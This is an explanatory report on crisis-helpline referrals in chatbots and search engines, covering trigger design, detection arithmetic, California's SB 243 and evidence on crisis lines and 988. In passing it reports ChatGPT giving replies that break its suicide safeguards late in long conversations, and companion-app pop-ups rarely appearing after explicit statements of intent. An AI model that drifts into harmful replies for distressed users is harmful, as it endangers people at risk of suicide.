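# Keyword-Triggered Crisis Referrals in Chatbots: Do They Help?

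## How chatbots come to show a crisis referral

A crisis referral is a message that points a user to a crisis line, an emergency service or other human help. A familiar example is the telephone number that a search engine shows above the results of a query about suicide. Social platforms, voice assistants and chatbots have since adopted the practice. In the United States the message usually gives 988, the number of the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. In Britain it tends to name Samaritans, and elsewhere many products link to an international directory of helplines. The user has normally not asked for the referral. Software displays it after detecting something in the user's words that suggests suicide or self-harm.

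People confide in chatbots in a way they do not confide in search engines. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that millions of people, including up to one in eight US adolescents, use chatbots as something like a therapist. Unlike a search engine, which gets a single query, a chatbot may receive the same person's account of a bad month, then of a crisis, then of the days after it.

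### The trigger and the form

Every crisis referral feature has two separate design elements: the trigger, which determines when a referral appears, and the form, which determines what the user then sees.

The oldest method is the keyword trigger, a rule that shows a referral when a message contains a word or phrase from a fixed list. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign text to a category, such as "crisis" or "not crisis", so it can flag a sentence that nobody thought to list. A chatbot can also refer people without a separate detector if its developer trains the language model that writes the replies to mention a helpline when the conversation suggests danger.

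A crisis referral can appear as a pop-up, which covers the conversation until the user closes it, or as a card or banner, which sits above or beside the text and lets the chat continue. It can also be a scripted reply that replaces the answer the chatbot would otherwise have given. One of the chatbot replies that Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce looks scripted, with an apology, a refusal and a link to a suicide-prevention association. Alternatively, the model writes the advice itself, in new words each time, perhaps with several helpline numbers and a suggestion to call a friend.

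One product can combine these methods. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it trains its chatbot, Claude, to point distressed users towards human support, and that it also uses a separate classifier to scan conversations and display a banner with local helplines. A user may therefore see the banner, Claude's own advice, both or neither.

### One message, three triggers

A user who has been talking about a lost job might write, "My family would be better off without me." The message contains no explicit word for suicide, but a clinician would still take note of it. The interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, holds that a desire for suicide can arise when people feel both that they are a burden and that they are cut off from others.

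A keyword trigger searches each message for listed phrases, such as "suicide" or "kill myself", and shows a referral only if it finds one. A message saying that a deadline "makes me want to kill myself" would trigger a referral even if the user was joking. The rule gives the same result for the same message every time and costs almost nothing to run. However, it checks one message at a time, so it ignores anything the user said earlier, such as that they had lost their job.

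A classifier turns the message into numbers and produces a score between 0 and 1. The card appears if the score reaches a threshold the developer chose beforehand, so a score of 0.62 would trigger it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The lost job can affect the score only if the developer feeds in enough of the conversation to include it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) attributes some of ChatGPT's failures to block harmful replies to a classifier that scored the severity too low, a problem the company was correcting by moving the thresholds.

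When the language model itself makes the referral, it generates its reply piece by piece from the whole conversation and the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), without a separate switch to trigger the referral. Training makes some replies more likely, such as one that acknowledges the feeling, asks directly about suicide and gives 988. The same message can still produce a helpline number one time and only sympathy the next. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later in the same conversation, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

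Evidence about keyword triggers therefore has to be kept separate from evidence about referrals that a model writes. A search engine's notice is a fixed box triggered by a list, so a study of it isn't evidence for or against the advice a language model writes. Likewise, Anthropic's published tests of Claude's replies don't measure the banner, which belongs to the Claude.ai website. Anthropic ran those tests without the system prompt, so the scores describe only the model's own writing. A researcher who queries a model through its developer interface also misses any banner that the website adds.

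### From a red telephone to Gemini's card

Google's suicide-hotline notice grew out of a letter from a mother whose child had swallowed something she thought was poisonous, Heussner (2010) reported in *Google 'Suicide' Search Feature Offers Lifeline*. She had searched Google for the emergency number and taken a while to find it. Google started showing the US poison-control number for searches such as "poison emergency". Its staff then looked for other emergencies they could handle the same way, approached the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, and worked out which searches should bring up the Lifeline's number. The notice went live in the United States around the start of April 2010. Milian's *Searching for suicide tips?* described a bright red telephone icon above the results.

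Google hand-picked the queries, aiming to include those that signalled an immediate crisis and leave out those that looked like general research. This produced odd boundaries, and according to Heussner, "suicidal thoughts" brought up the helpline number in the first version but "I want to end my life" did not. In *Suicide prevention resources on Google Search*, Merritt (2022) reported that the notice had spread to dozens of countries and announced the switch to 988 in the US. A separate literature examines whether the notice has done any good.

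Voice assistants came next, with scripted replies. *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health* (Miner, Milstein and colleagues, 2016) tested the assistants on 68 phones with nine standard statements and questions, repeated until no new answers came. In reply to "I want to commit suicide", Apple's Siri gave the Lifeline's number and offered to call it. Google Now gave the number along with the Lifeline's hours and languages. Samsung's S Voice replied with various stock consolations, such as "But there's so much life ahead of you", but gave no number, and Microsoft's Cortana ran a web search. No assistant offered a helpline in reply to "I am depressed".

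*Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* reports a June 2018 retest in which two of four assistants answered the suicide statement appropriately, the same proportion as two years earlier. The answers about rape and abuse had improved. Both studies recorded the assistants' replies, but neither could examine the software to see what triggered them.

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or character to talk to, show crisis referrals in different ways. Replika placed a "Get Help" button above the text field, and a user who tapped "I'm in crisis" saw a warning and a hotline number. This design needs no detection because users identify themselves. 404 Media reported that Replika also sends a hotline link when a user seems suicidal. Character.AI announced a crisis pop-up in October 2024, after the family of a user who had killed himself sued the company. When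 Futurism tried suicide-themed characters on Character.AI, the pop-up rarely appeared, even after explicit and urgent statements of intent.

General-purpose chatbots at first relied on advice written by the model and added fixed elements later. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond supportively to messages from users in crisis. By 2026, ChatGPT also displayed a "Help is available" message with 988 details, as shown in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*.

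Google redesigned the equivalent card in its chatbot Gemini in April 2026. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe a "one-touch" interface from which a user can call, text, chat or open the hotline's website. They write that once the interface has appeared, the option to seek help "will remain clearly available throughout the remainder of the conversation". That would be true whether the card stays at full size or shrinks to a small link. Even so, this commitment goes further than Claude's banner, which users can dismiss and which, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, does not come back for about two hours.

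### What companies disclose about their triggers

Few operators of current chatbots say that they use a fixed word list. One that does is flrt ai, a small companion app whose *Safety & Crisis Support* page describes a keyword scan that works alongside a classifier. Character.AI is the best-known possible case, but the evidence is second-hand. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* used the word "keywords" to describe the October 2024 pop-up. That December, Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) quoted the company's own description, which was that "language referencing suicide or self-harm" was detected "in certain cases". That could equally describe a classifier. Futurism's test does not settle the question either. If there was a word list, it should have caught explicit statements, so either the list was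 very short or the pop-up did not operate in every conversation.

The companies behind the largest chatbots describe methods other than keyword matching. Anthropic says it uses a classifier. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the logic for referring people to 988 or Samaritans is "built into model behavior", with separate classifiers that block unsafe replies. Google says only that Gemini "recognizes" a conversation that indicates a potential crisis. The policy that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise refers to prompts flagged as "high-probability" for self-harm, which suggests a scored classifier rather than a keyword list. Meta publishes a classifier, Llama Guard, that outside developers can choose to use. For its own assistant, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) attributes the alerts to "signals developed with experts".

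However, Saltz and Leibowicz also write that all the companies they cover have at least filters triggered by "words or phrases" related to suicide in a single message. They may mean literal word lists, or they may be using the phrase loosely for any filter that examines one message at a time. The companies' own documents favour the second reading, though a company could easily run a list behind its classifier without mentioning it.

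Smaller operators often disclose less. CHAI's *Safety Center* states that the companion app scans every user message in real time, refuses or replaces the reply, and shows a crisis notification, but it does not explain how the scan works. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for the chatbot Pi, starts from the point where crisis content "is detected".

These protocols exist largely because of the law. California requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to publish their protocol for doing so. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, counts nearly a dozen US states with requirements to detect and refer. Several of those laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection without defining them, and an operator can apparently comply with a single vague sentence. A stricter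 California bill would require operators to identify a credible crisis "through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026).

### Degrees of suicidal risk

For any trigger, someone has to decide which messages it should catch. Clinicians rank suicidal thinking by severity. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, or not to wake up, without any thought of killing oneself. Active ideation is the thought of killing oneself. Intent means that the person has some intention of acting on that thought, and a person with a plan has also worked out the details.

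The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a standard interview, divides suicidal thinking into five steps: a wish to be dead; active but unspecific thoughts of suicide; active thoughts that include a method but no intent to act; active thoughts with some intent to act; and intent with a specific plan. It records preparations and attempts separately, as behaviour. Self-injury without any wish to die is distinct from suicidal thinking and behaviour, though they often occur in the same people. People can move up or down these steps, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a person can approach a crisis and return to stability within one conversation.

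Operators seem to set different thresholds for showing a crisis referral. In its 2025 account, OpenAI ties the hotline referral to "suicidal intent", which is a high threshold if read strictly. Anthropic sets its banner to appear for any thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and also for fiction centred on those themes. Two products can therefore respond differently to the same message even when both work as intended.

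### Measuring detection

Research on detection often uses three measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and a true case it does not flag is a false negative. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, and a non-case it flags is a false positive. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases.

The last of these depends heavily on how common true cases are. Imagine 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are at risk, and a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity:

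| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not at risk | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

The system flags 5,850 people and is right about 900 of them, a positive predictive value of about 15 percent. In general, with prevalence as the share of people who are true cases:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

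If only 100 of the 100,000 were at risk, the same system would flag 90 of them along with 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 percent of the people flagged would be at risk. Lowering a classifier's threshold or lengthening a word list catches more true cases but also flags more people who are in no danger.

All these figures depend on what counts as a "true case". It might be a message that clinicians would label as suicidal, a person who is currently thinking of suicide, or a person who later makes an attempt, and the same detector will score very differently under each definition. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a study counted only those deaths as true cases, a system that identified high-risk people flawlessly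 would still have a positive predictive value of 3 or 4 percent.

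## What it means for a referral to help

A crisis referral leads to help only if several things happen in turn. The person at risk has to express it in some form, the software has to detect it, and the person has to notice the message that appears. They then have to contact the service, and the service has to do them some good. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of getting all the way through is a product of conditional probabilities:

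P(helped by this route) = P(expressed) × P(detected | expressed) × P(noticed | detected) × P(contacted | noticed) × P(helped | contacted)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability applies only to cases where all the earlier steps succeeded. P(detected | expressed) is the detector's sensitivity among people who have expressed something it could detect. Multiplying P(noticed | detected) by P(contacted | noticed) gives uptake, the share of people shown a referral who then use it.

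### Where the chain loses people

Suppose 10,000 people at risk use a chatbot in some period. The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Probability | People remaining | People helped if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses the risk | 0.6 | 6,000 | 720 (67% more) |
| System detects it | 0.9 | 5,400 | 480 (11% more) |
| Notices the referral | 0.8 | 4,320 | 540 (25% more) |
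| Contacts the service | 0.2 | 864 | 2,160 (five times as many) |
| Gets help from it | 0.5 | 432 | 864 (twice as many) |

Only 432 of the 10,000 get help. Perfecting one step can multiply that number by at most 1 divided by the step's current probability. Perfecting a detector that already works 90 percent of the time would therefore add at most 11 percent, while perfecting contact, now at 0.2, would increase the number fivefold. Nobody will persuade every distressed user to call, but raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.25 would help more people than perfect detection would. If a keyword trigger misses four out of five people at risk, though, improving detection could help as much as improving contact.

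The steps also affect one another. A better detector would find 600 more people in this example, and at the rates in the table, 48 of them would get help. But the people a weak detector misses may be those who hint at a crisis rather than state it, and they may be less willing to call. If they were half as likely to call, 24 of them would get help.

The product also counts people who would have found the number without the chatbot. If 600 of the 864 callers would have called anyway, the referral produced 264 calls, and about 132 people got help because of it. The formula leaves out people who felt better just for being taken seriously, and people the message put off.

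There are few real figures for these steps. Wise (2026) reports in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. That figure covers everyone in crisis, not just people who have just seen a referral, so it can't go straight into the formula, but it does suggest that people often don't make contact. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crisis avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that others don't know helplines exist. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy, surveyed US adults under 50 about where they would look for support. She told Scientific American, for *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, that far more named generative AI than the Lifeline.

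A person who gives up in a queue has "contacted" a crisis service without reaching anyone. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 988's answer rates for calls rose between July 2022 and September 2025, while those for texts and chats fluctuated. The federal agency in charge had set local centres a goal of answering more than 90 percent of texts and chats by September 2026.

### From display to death

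Studies of referrals measure their success at different points along the chain. From the weakest evidence of benefit to the strongest, the usual outcomes are:

1. the system displayed a referral;
2. the user clicked on it;
3. the user contacted the service;
4. the user's distress or suicidal thinking eased;
5. the user did not go on to self-harm or die by suicide, and otherwise would have.

Success at one level doesn't establish success at the next. Typing test messages into a chatbot shows whether a referral appears, but not what a distressed person would do with it. Clicks are a poor guide to contact, since a user can open the link without contacting anyone, or dial 988 without clicking. What people say they will do is also a poor guide. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers a Dutch trial in which a short message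 about barriers to calling raised people's stated likelihood of contacting a helpline later, but not their use of the helpline link.

The hardest thing to check is whether easing distress prevents deaths. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, a study of suicidal callers, found that intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality. But callers who end the call calmer may have been in less danger from the start, so the finding doesn't show that calming a caller lowers the later risk.

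Death is also rare, even among people who think seriously about suicide. In the United States, 14.3 million people reported such thoughts in 2024 and 2.2 million reported an attempt, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts*. There were 49,246 suicide deaths in 2023, or very roughly one for every 300 people with serious thoughts of suicide.

Because deaths are rare, a trial must be very large to detect a change in them. Suppose that a referral leads an extra 10 percent of those who see it to call, and that the call halves a caller's risk of dying within the year. Both figures are generous. Deaths among everyone shown the referral would then fall by 5 percent, from about 333 to 317 per 100,000. A trial would need around 1.8 million people at risk in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A study that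 finds no effect on deaths may therefore have been too small to detect one.

### What California counts

The law tends to measure the lowest of these outcomes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some voice-activated speakers. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may well cover general-purpose chatbots, although a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions.

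An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users at all unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The crisis referral is part of this protocol, and the duty to show it covers self-harm as well as suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027 the operator must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report covers three things:

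- how many crisis referral notifications the operator issued in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation;
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The only number on that list is a count of referrals displayed. It depends on both how many users expressed risk and how many of them the system detected, with no way to separate the two, and it includes false positives. If an operator reports 50,000 notifications, they might have gone to 50,000 people once each or to 5,000 people ten times each, and some of those people may have been joking. The count doesn't show whether anyone noticed the message, called the number or felt better. The protocols describe how detection is supposed to work, but not how often it works. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal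 ideation", but the results aren't among the items to report. An operator that wanted to share its click counts would have to publish them elsewhere, because the report may include only the listed information.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It would also have required regular audits by an independent third party. A count of detections leaves out everyone the detector missed. Auditors could have estimated that number by having clinicians read a sample of unflagged conversations, but the bill required them only to check compliance. The enacted text omits both the audits and the count of suicidal talk started by the chatbot.

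Enforcement also centres on whether notices are displayed. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator risks such a suit if it fails to show a required notice, but the statute doesn't prohibit showing too many, so the cautious choice is to show more. Other states seem to target the same steps, since the laws Hanson counted also require detection and referral.

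### Why a comparison group matters

People tend to contact a crisis line when they feel at their worst, and most of them would feel somewhat better later even if nobody had answered. If researchers only compare distress before and after a call, they attribute all of the improvement to the call, including any that would have happened without it. Spahn and colleagues summarise a US trial of a website for men with depression or suicidal thoughts. All 421 participants received a screening and information about support services, and one group was also directed to the website. Suicidal thinking fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so the website would have looked effective if the trial had only measured the group directed to it.

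Comparing callers with non-callers can mislead in the opposite way, by making a helpline seem to raise the risk of suicide. A study of older people in Hong Kong matched helpline records with coroners' records over four years. It found 86.3 suicides per 100,000 among men who had used the helpline, against 32.6 among older men in general. The rates for women were 42.8 and 16.7. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) point out in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* that people who call are already at higher risk, which is a likelier explanation for the 2.6-fold difference than harm from the helpline.

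Random assignment solves both problems, but in its simplest form it would mean withholding the number from some people who have just said they want to die. Few ethics committees would accept that. Nobody knows whether referrals work, so nobody knows that the control group would be worse off. That uncertainty helps justify randomizing the wording or placement of a message, where no version is known to be better, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the number itself, which takes almost no effort to show and might save a life. In California, the operator of a companion chatbot would also break the law by leaving out the notification for a control group.

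Researchers therefore compare one form of help with another, or introduce a change at different places at different times. These designs can show that a trained counsellor helps more than an untrained one, but not that an ordinary call helps more than no call. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit of their own trial in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*.

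### Do crisis lines help the people who reach them?

Most of the evidence is about telephone calls. In one study that Hoffberg and colleagues review, Mishara and colleagues had silent monitors listen to 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec. The monitors rated each caller's suicidal urgency at the start and end of the call on a seven-point scale, from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to act within 24 hours. Urgency fell in 16 percent of calls, did not change in 76 percent and rose in 7.8 percent.

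These figures are slightly less bleak than they look. A caller who starts at the bottom of the scale can't score any lower, and for someone near the top, an hour without getting worse may matter a good deal. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the 16 percent might have improved anyway. The researchers also tried to reach callers a week later and got data for only 8.7 percent of the original sample. *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, an earlier study by Mishara and Daigle of 617 calls to two centres, found that urgency fell in 27 percent and depressive mood in 14 percent.

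Results from other studies seem more encouraging, partly because they are averages. Raters who listened to 100 taped calls to an Australian children's helpline found a significant drop in suicidal thinking during the call, although 14 percent of callers were still suicidal at the end. Taiwanese researchers found lower distress and suicidality in the records of 63,696 hotline callers. An average can fall significantly even if most individuals don't change, especially in a sample of that size, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the Quebec ones.

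The improvement may outlast the call. Kalafat and colleagues studied 1,617 callers to US crisis hotlines and reached about half of them again, on average 13 days later. Distress and hopelessness fell during the call and had fallen further by the follow-up. These results are consistent with the calls working, but also with people calling during a bad week that then passed.

The best controlled evidence concerns training. Gould and colleagues randomised the order in which US Lifeline centres received a course in suicide intervention, and monitored 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 74 percent higher when the counsellor had taken the course. What happens during a call evidently matters, and quality varies. When silent monitors listened to 1,431 US crisis calls in 2003 and 2004, they found that helpers never asked half the callers about suicidal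 thoughts, and that nearly 16 percent of calls fell below minimum standards. In Quebec, urgency rose in 12.2 percent of calls taken by less experienced helpers and in 5.4 percent of those taken by helpers with more than 140 hours of experience.

A crisis line often ends the conversation with a referral of its own, which the caller must then follow up. Of 654 Lifeline callers whom counsellors referred to health care, about 42 percent had followed through roughly two weeks later. The rate was 60 percent for callers with insurance and 36 percent for those without. Follow-through was much higher among veterans. Most of the 13,444 callers in a study of the Veterans Crisis Line came in for care within a week of the referral, but 91 percent of them had already used the veterans' health system in the previous five years.

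### Texts and chats

A chatbot user may well prefer typing to talking, so the results for text and chat services are especially relevant, but there are fewer of them. Hoffberg and colleagues searched the literature in 2018 and found three studies of chat and none of text messaging.

Canadian researchers have since studied a sample of 146 users of a national text line. After using it, 78 percent reported being less upset and 54 percent felt better able to cope. In the largest chat study, Gould and colleagues surveyed 13,130 users of the US Lifeline's chat service. Among the suicidal users, two-thirds found the chat helpful and 45 percent said they felt less suicidal, while about 30 percent reported no change and 12 percent felt worse.

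Janssen and colleagues trained counsellors at the chat service of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention organisation, in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that draws out a person's own reasons for change. They compared chats before and after the training. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "I feel the urge to kill myself" fell by about 1.5 points during a chat, and the training made no difference. The analysis covered 756 of the 14,419 people who visited the service in that period. Some of the others had spoken to counsellors outside the study. The closing questionnaire was also voluntary, and satisfied visitors may have been more likely to fill it in.

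Missing data limits what can be concluded from an earlier study of the same service. Raters read 526 chat logs for changes in the visitor's ambivalence about suicide. They recorded an improvement in 18 chats, a deterioration in 15 and no change in 156. The remaining 337, almost two-thirds, had no rating. On this measure, the study provides little evidence either way, although Spahn and colleagues count it as evidence of positive effects comparable to those of telephone lines.

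The two reviews differ more in tone than in substance. Hoffberg and colleagues examined 33 studies and judged 80 percent to be at high risk of bias. They judged only the Hong Kong study to be at low risk, and it was not designed to test whether the helpline worked. Two of the 33 were randomised trials, one of which tested programmes for worried relatives and friends of suicidal men. They concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking, but still found "initial support" for the services. Spahn and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe the evidence for telephone and text services as "robust", but they did not appraise the quality of the studies and mostly found agreement among uncontrolled ones. Ten before-and-after studies with the same flaw can all agree and all overstate the benefit. Many callers probably do feel better by the end of a call or chat, but it is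 much less certain how much of that improvement the service causes and how long it lasts.

### The 988 line and suicide deaths

The United States replaced the Lifeline's ten-digit number with 988 in July 2022 and put more than $1.5 billion into crisis centres. Use grew quickly, and by 2026 the service had received more than 23 million calls, texts and chats, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). A change that large lets researchers look for an effect on deaths, and two studies published in 2026 reached different conclusions.

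In a *JAMA* research letter, Patel, Liu and Jena compared suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 with a projection based on the trend before the 988 Lifeline launched. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths between July 2022 and December 2024, 11 percent fewer than the projected 39,901. Deaths were 18.2 percent below projection in the ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146 percent), and 10.6 percent below in the ten where they grew least (by 24 percent). The researchers found no similar fall among young people in England, and no significant change in US cancer deaths, which 988 could not have affected.

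The result is promising, but it depends heavily on the projection. Suicide rates also change direction for other reasons, and any other cause that began to lower them after 2022 would show up here as an effect of 988. The result also depends on the age group. Patel told the Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) that the possible effect seemed slight when the team first looked at all ages together, and that the clear decline appeared only when they separated the figures by age. Younger people use the line more, so the pattern makes sense, but a result found in a subgroup needs confirmation.

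The comparison between states is weaker than it first appears. A straight line through the two groups implies that deaths would have been about 9 percent below projection in a state where calls had not grown. Two points are weak evidence for a linear relationship, but they suggest that most of the shortfall in deaths had little to do with growth in calls. Ueda-Ballmer also noted that states with high uptake may invest more in suicide prevention generally.

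*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) addresses some of these problems. Before 988, some states answered nearly all of their own calls, while others left many to be answered elsewhere. The second group therefore had more room to improve with the new funding. The paper compares changes in the two groups, so that anything affecting the whole country equally cancels out. The second group did start answering more of its own calls, but suicide deaths did not detectably fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

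Both studies could be right. If the shorter number and the publicity around it saved lives equally in every state, Hansen and colleagues' method would cancel out that benefit along with everything else that affected all states equally. Their study does count against the idea that adding capacity to crisis lines is enough by itself to reduce deaths. On that narrower question, it is the stronger of the two studies because it doesn't require guessing what the national trend would have been.

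Suicide deaths rose by nearly 250 in 2025, after two years of decline, while contacts to 988 kept growing, according to provisional figures in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). The increase was about half a percent, and neither it nor the earlier decline proves whether the line works.

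## What search-engine helpline notices have achieved

Google has shown helpline notices since 2010, so researchers have had more time to study them than the cards and banners in chatbots. In most studies, researchers check whether the notice appears, which anyone can do by typing in queries. Studying what people do next is much harder, because it requires combining the search company's records of who saw the notice with the helpline's records of who called.

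### How often the notice appears

Google does not disclose which queries trigger its notice. To find out, Haim, Arendt and Scherr programmed 1,200 simulated users, each with its own cookies, to run about 23,000 searches on German Google in one week of February 2015 (*Abyss or Shelter?*, 2017). Some searched for help with suicidal thoughts and some for ways to die, while a control group searched for unrelated words. The notice appeared after 11 percent of the searches for help and 25 percent of the searches for ways to die, or 31 percent if the simulated user also clicked on the top result. It never appeared for the control group.

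Each simulated user behind these averages saw the notice either on every search or on none, and the same phrase often triggered it for one user but not for another. Neither the wording nor the time of day explained the difference. The researchers suggested that Google might be showing the notice to a random share of users, which would be close to a controlled experiment. Google did not answer their questions. The averages may be wrong, because the paper reports that 86 simulated users saw the notice, but its percentages imply about 156.

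The same three researchers, Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), then extended the method to 11 countries in *Equal access to online information?*, starting a new browser session for every search. They found that how often the notice appeared depended heavily on the location and language of the search. In 2017 it appeared after 92 percent of harmful searches in the United States and Britain, 36 percent in Japan, 22 percent in Germany and 20 percent in South Korea. They also cite an earlier Australian check in which the notice appeared for 8 of 26 terms.

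News of a celebrity's suicide can lead to imitation, so searches about such deaths are an obvious place for a helpline notice. Arendt, Haim and Scherr (2020), in *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*, ran 137,937 German-language searches from four countries in April 2019. In Germany and Switzerland, searches for one of the German words for "suicide" brought up the notice about half the time, but it never appeared when they added the name of a celebrity who had died by suicide. In Austria and Belgium, it did not appear for any search, except when a server that was meant to look Belgian briefly reverted to its real location in Frankfurt.

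Arendt and colleagues concluded that Google was probably matching queries exactly against a keyword list. That would explain why adding a name made the notice disappear, but not why a single word triggered it only half the time. Google must also have applied some other rule, perhaps again showing the notice for only a random share of searches.

American results from the end of 2019 show a similar weakness. Haim, Scherr and Arendt (2021), in *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*, found the notice after 99.7 percent of harmful searches with no added words. The rate fell to 52.4 percent when they added an unrelated word and to 24.6 percent when they added a drug name. For individual drugs, it ranged from zero to 91 percent. Thinking about a method is a step up in severity, so the notice was missing more often in cases that may have been more dangerous.

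### Improvement, mostly in English

In the largest audit, *Algorithms without frontiers?*, Scherr, Arendt and Haim (2022) repeated the 2017 tests in March and April 2021, with 1.6 million searches in 17 countries. They found that coverage had improved a great deal. In Germany the display rate rose by 68 percentage points for harmful searches and by 63 points, to 76 percent, for help-seeking ones. South Korea and Japan also saw large increases. In Canada, the notice had not appeared at all in 2017 but now appeared for every harmful search in English.

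Within multilingual countries, though, how often the notice appeared still depended on the language of the search. The table gives the percentage of searches that brought it up in mid-March 2021.

| Country | Language | Harmful searches | Help-seeking searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 100 | 68 |
| United States | Spanish | 94 | 25 |
| Canada | English | 100 | 69 |
| Canada | French | 99 | 62 |
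| India | English | 100 | 68 |
| India | Hindi | 13 | 0 |
| India | Telugu | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | English | 100 | 69 |
| Singapore | Mandarin or Malay | 0 | 0 |

The notice never appeared in Bahrain, South Africa or Sweden. Sweden was among the countries to which Google extended its emergency notices in 2010, but Google promised each country only "one or more" of them, so Sweden may have received just the poison-control number.

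In almost every row, people looking for help were less likely to see the notice than people looking for a way to die, so many of those who seemed most willing to use it didn't see it. The gap may reflect Google's original aim of catching immediate crises, or an assumption that people searching for help will find it in the ordinary results.

These rates can also change quickly. In mid-March the notice appeared after 69 percent of help-seeking searches in Canadian English, but two weeks later, with the same setup, it appeared after only 37 percent. Rates fell similarly over the month in Britain, Australia and Ireland, but stayed at 68 percent in the United States. Google may have edited its list or been testing a change. Scherr and colleagues describe display rates as very stable, but an audit of one week evidently can't be relied on to describe the next month.

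Other search engines showed hotline information less often than Google. In *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues (2021) tried ten queries from within the United States, each in both English and Spanish. Google showed hotline information for 55 percent of the searches, Bing for 35 percent and DuckDuckGo for 10 percent. Across the three engines, the rate was 53 percent in English and 13 percent in Spanish. The exact percentages mean little with only 20 searches per engine, but the gap between the languages matches the larger audit.

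Some of the ten queries came from research on searches made by people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The larger audits mostly used phrases that researchers and local experts had compiled, and gave each phrase equal weight. A display rate of 100 percent therefore means that Google showed the notice for every phrase on the researchers' list. Many suicidal people who used Google will have typed something else, so the notice may not have reached them.

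The newest audit, Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), tested Google's AI-written search answers from May to July 2026 on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. It covered AI Overview, which writes a summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a chatbot within the search engine. The testers judged that 214 of their prompts to each feature, on subjects including suicide, eating disorders and psychosis, called for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overview gave a suitable referral in 58 percent of these cases and AI Mode in 77 percent.

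Google said it could not recreate or verify the findings and that hotlines appear when relevant, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, both tied to Google's competitors, but says its funders play no part in testing or scoring. Its figures cover model-written replies, so they do not update the display rates for the fixed notice.

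### Searches after the notice

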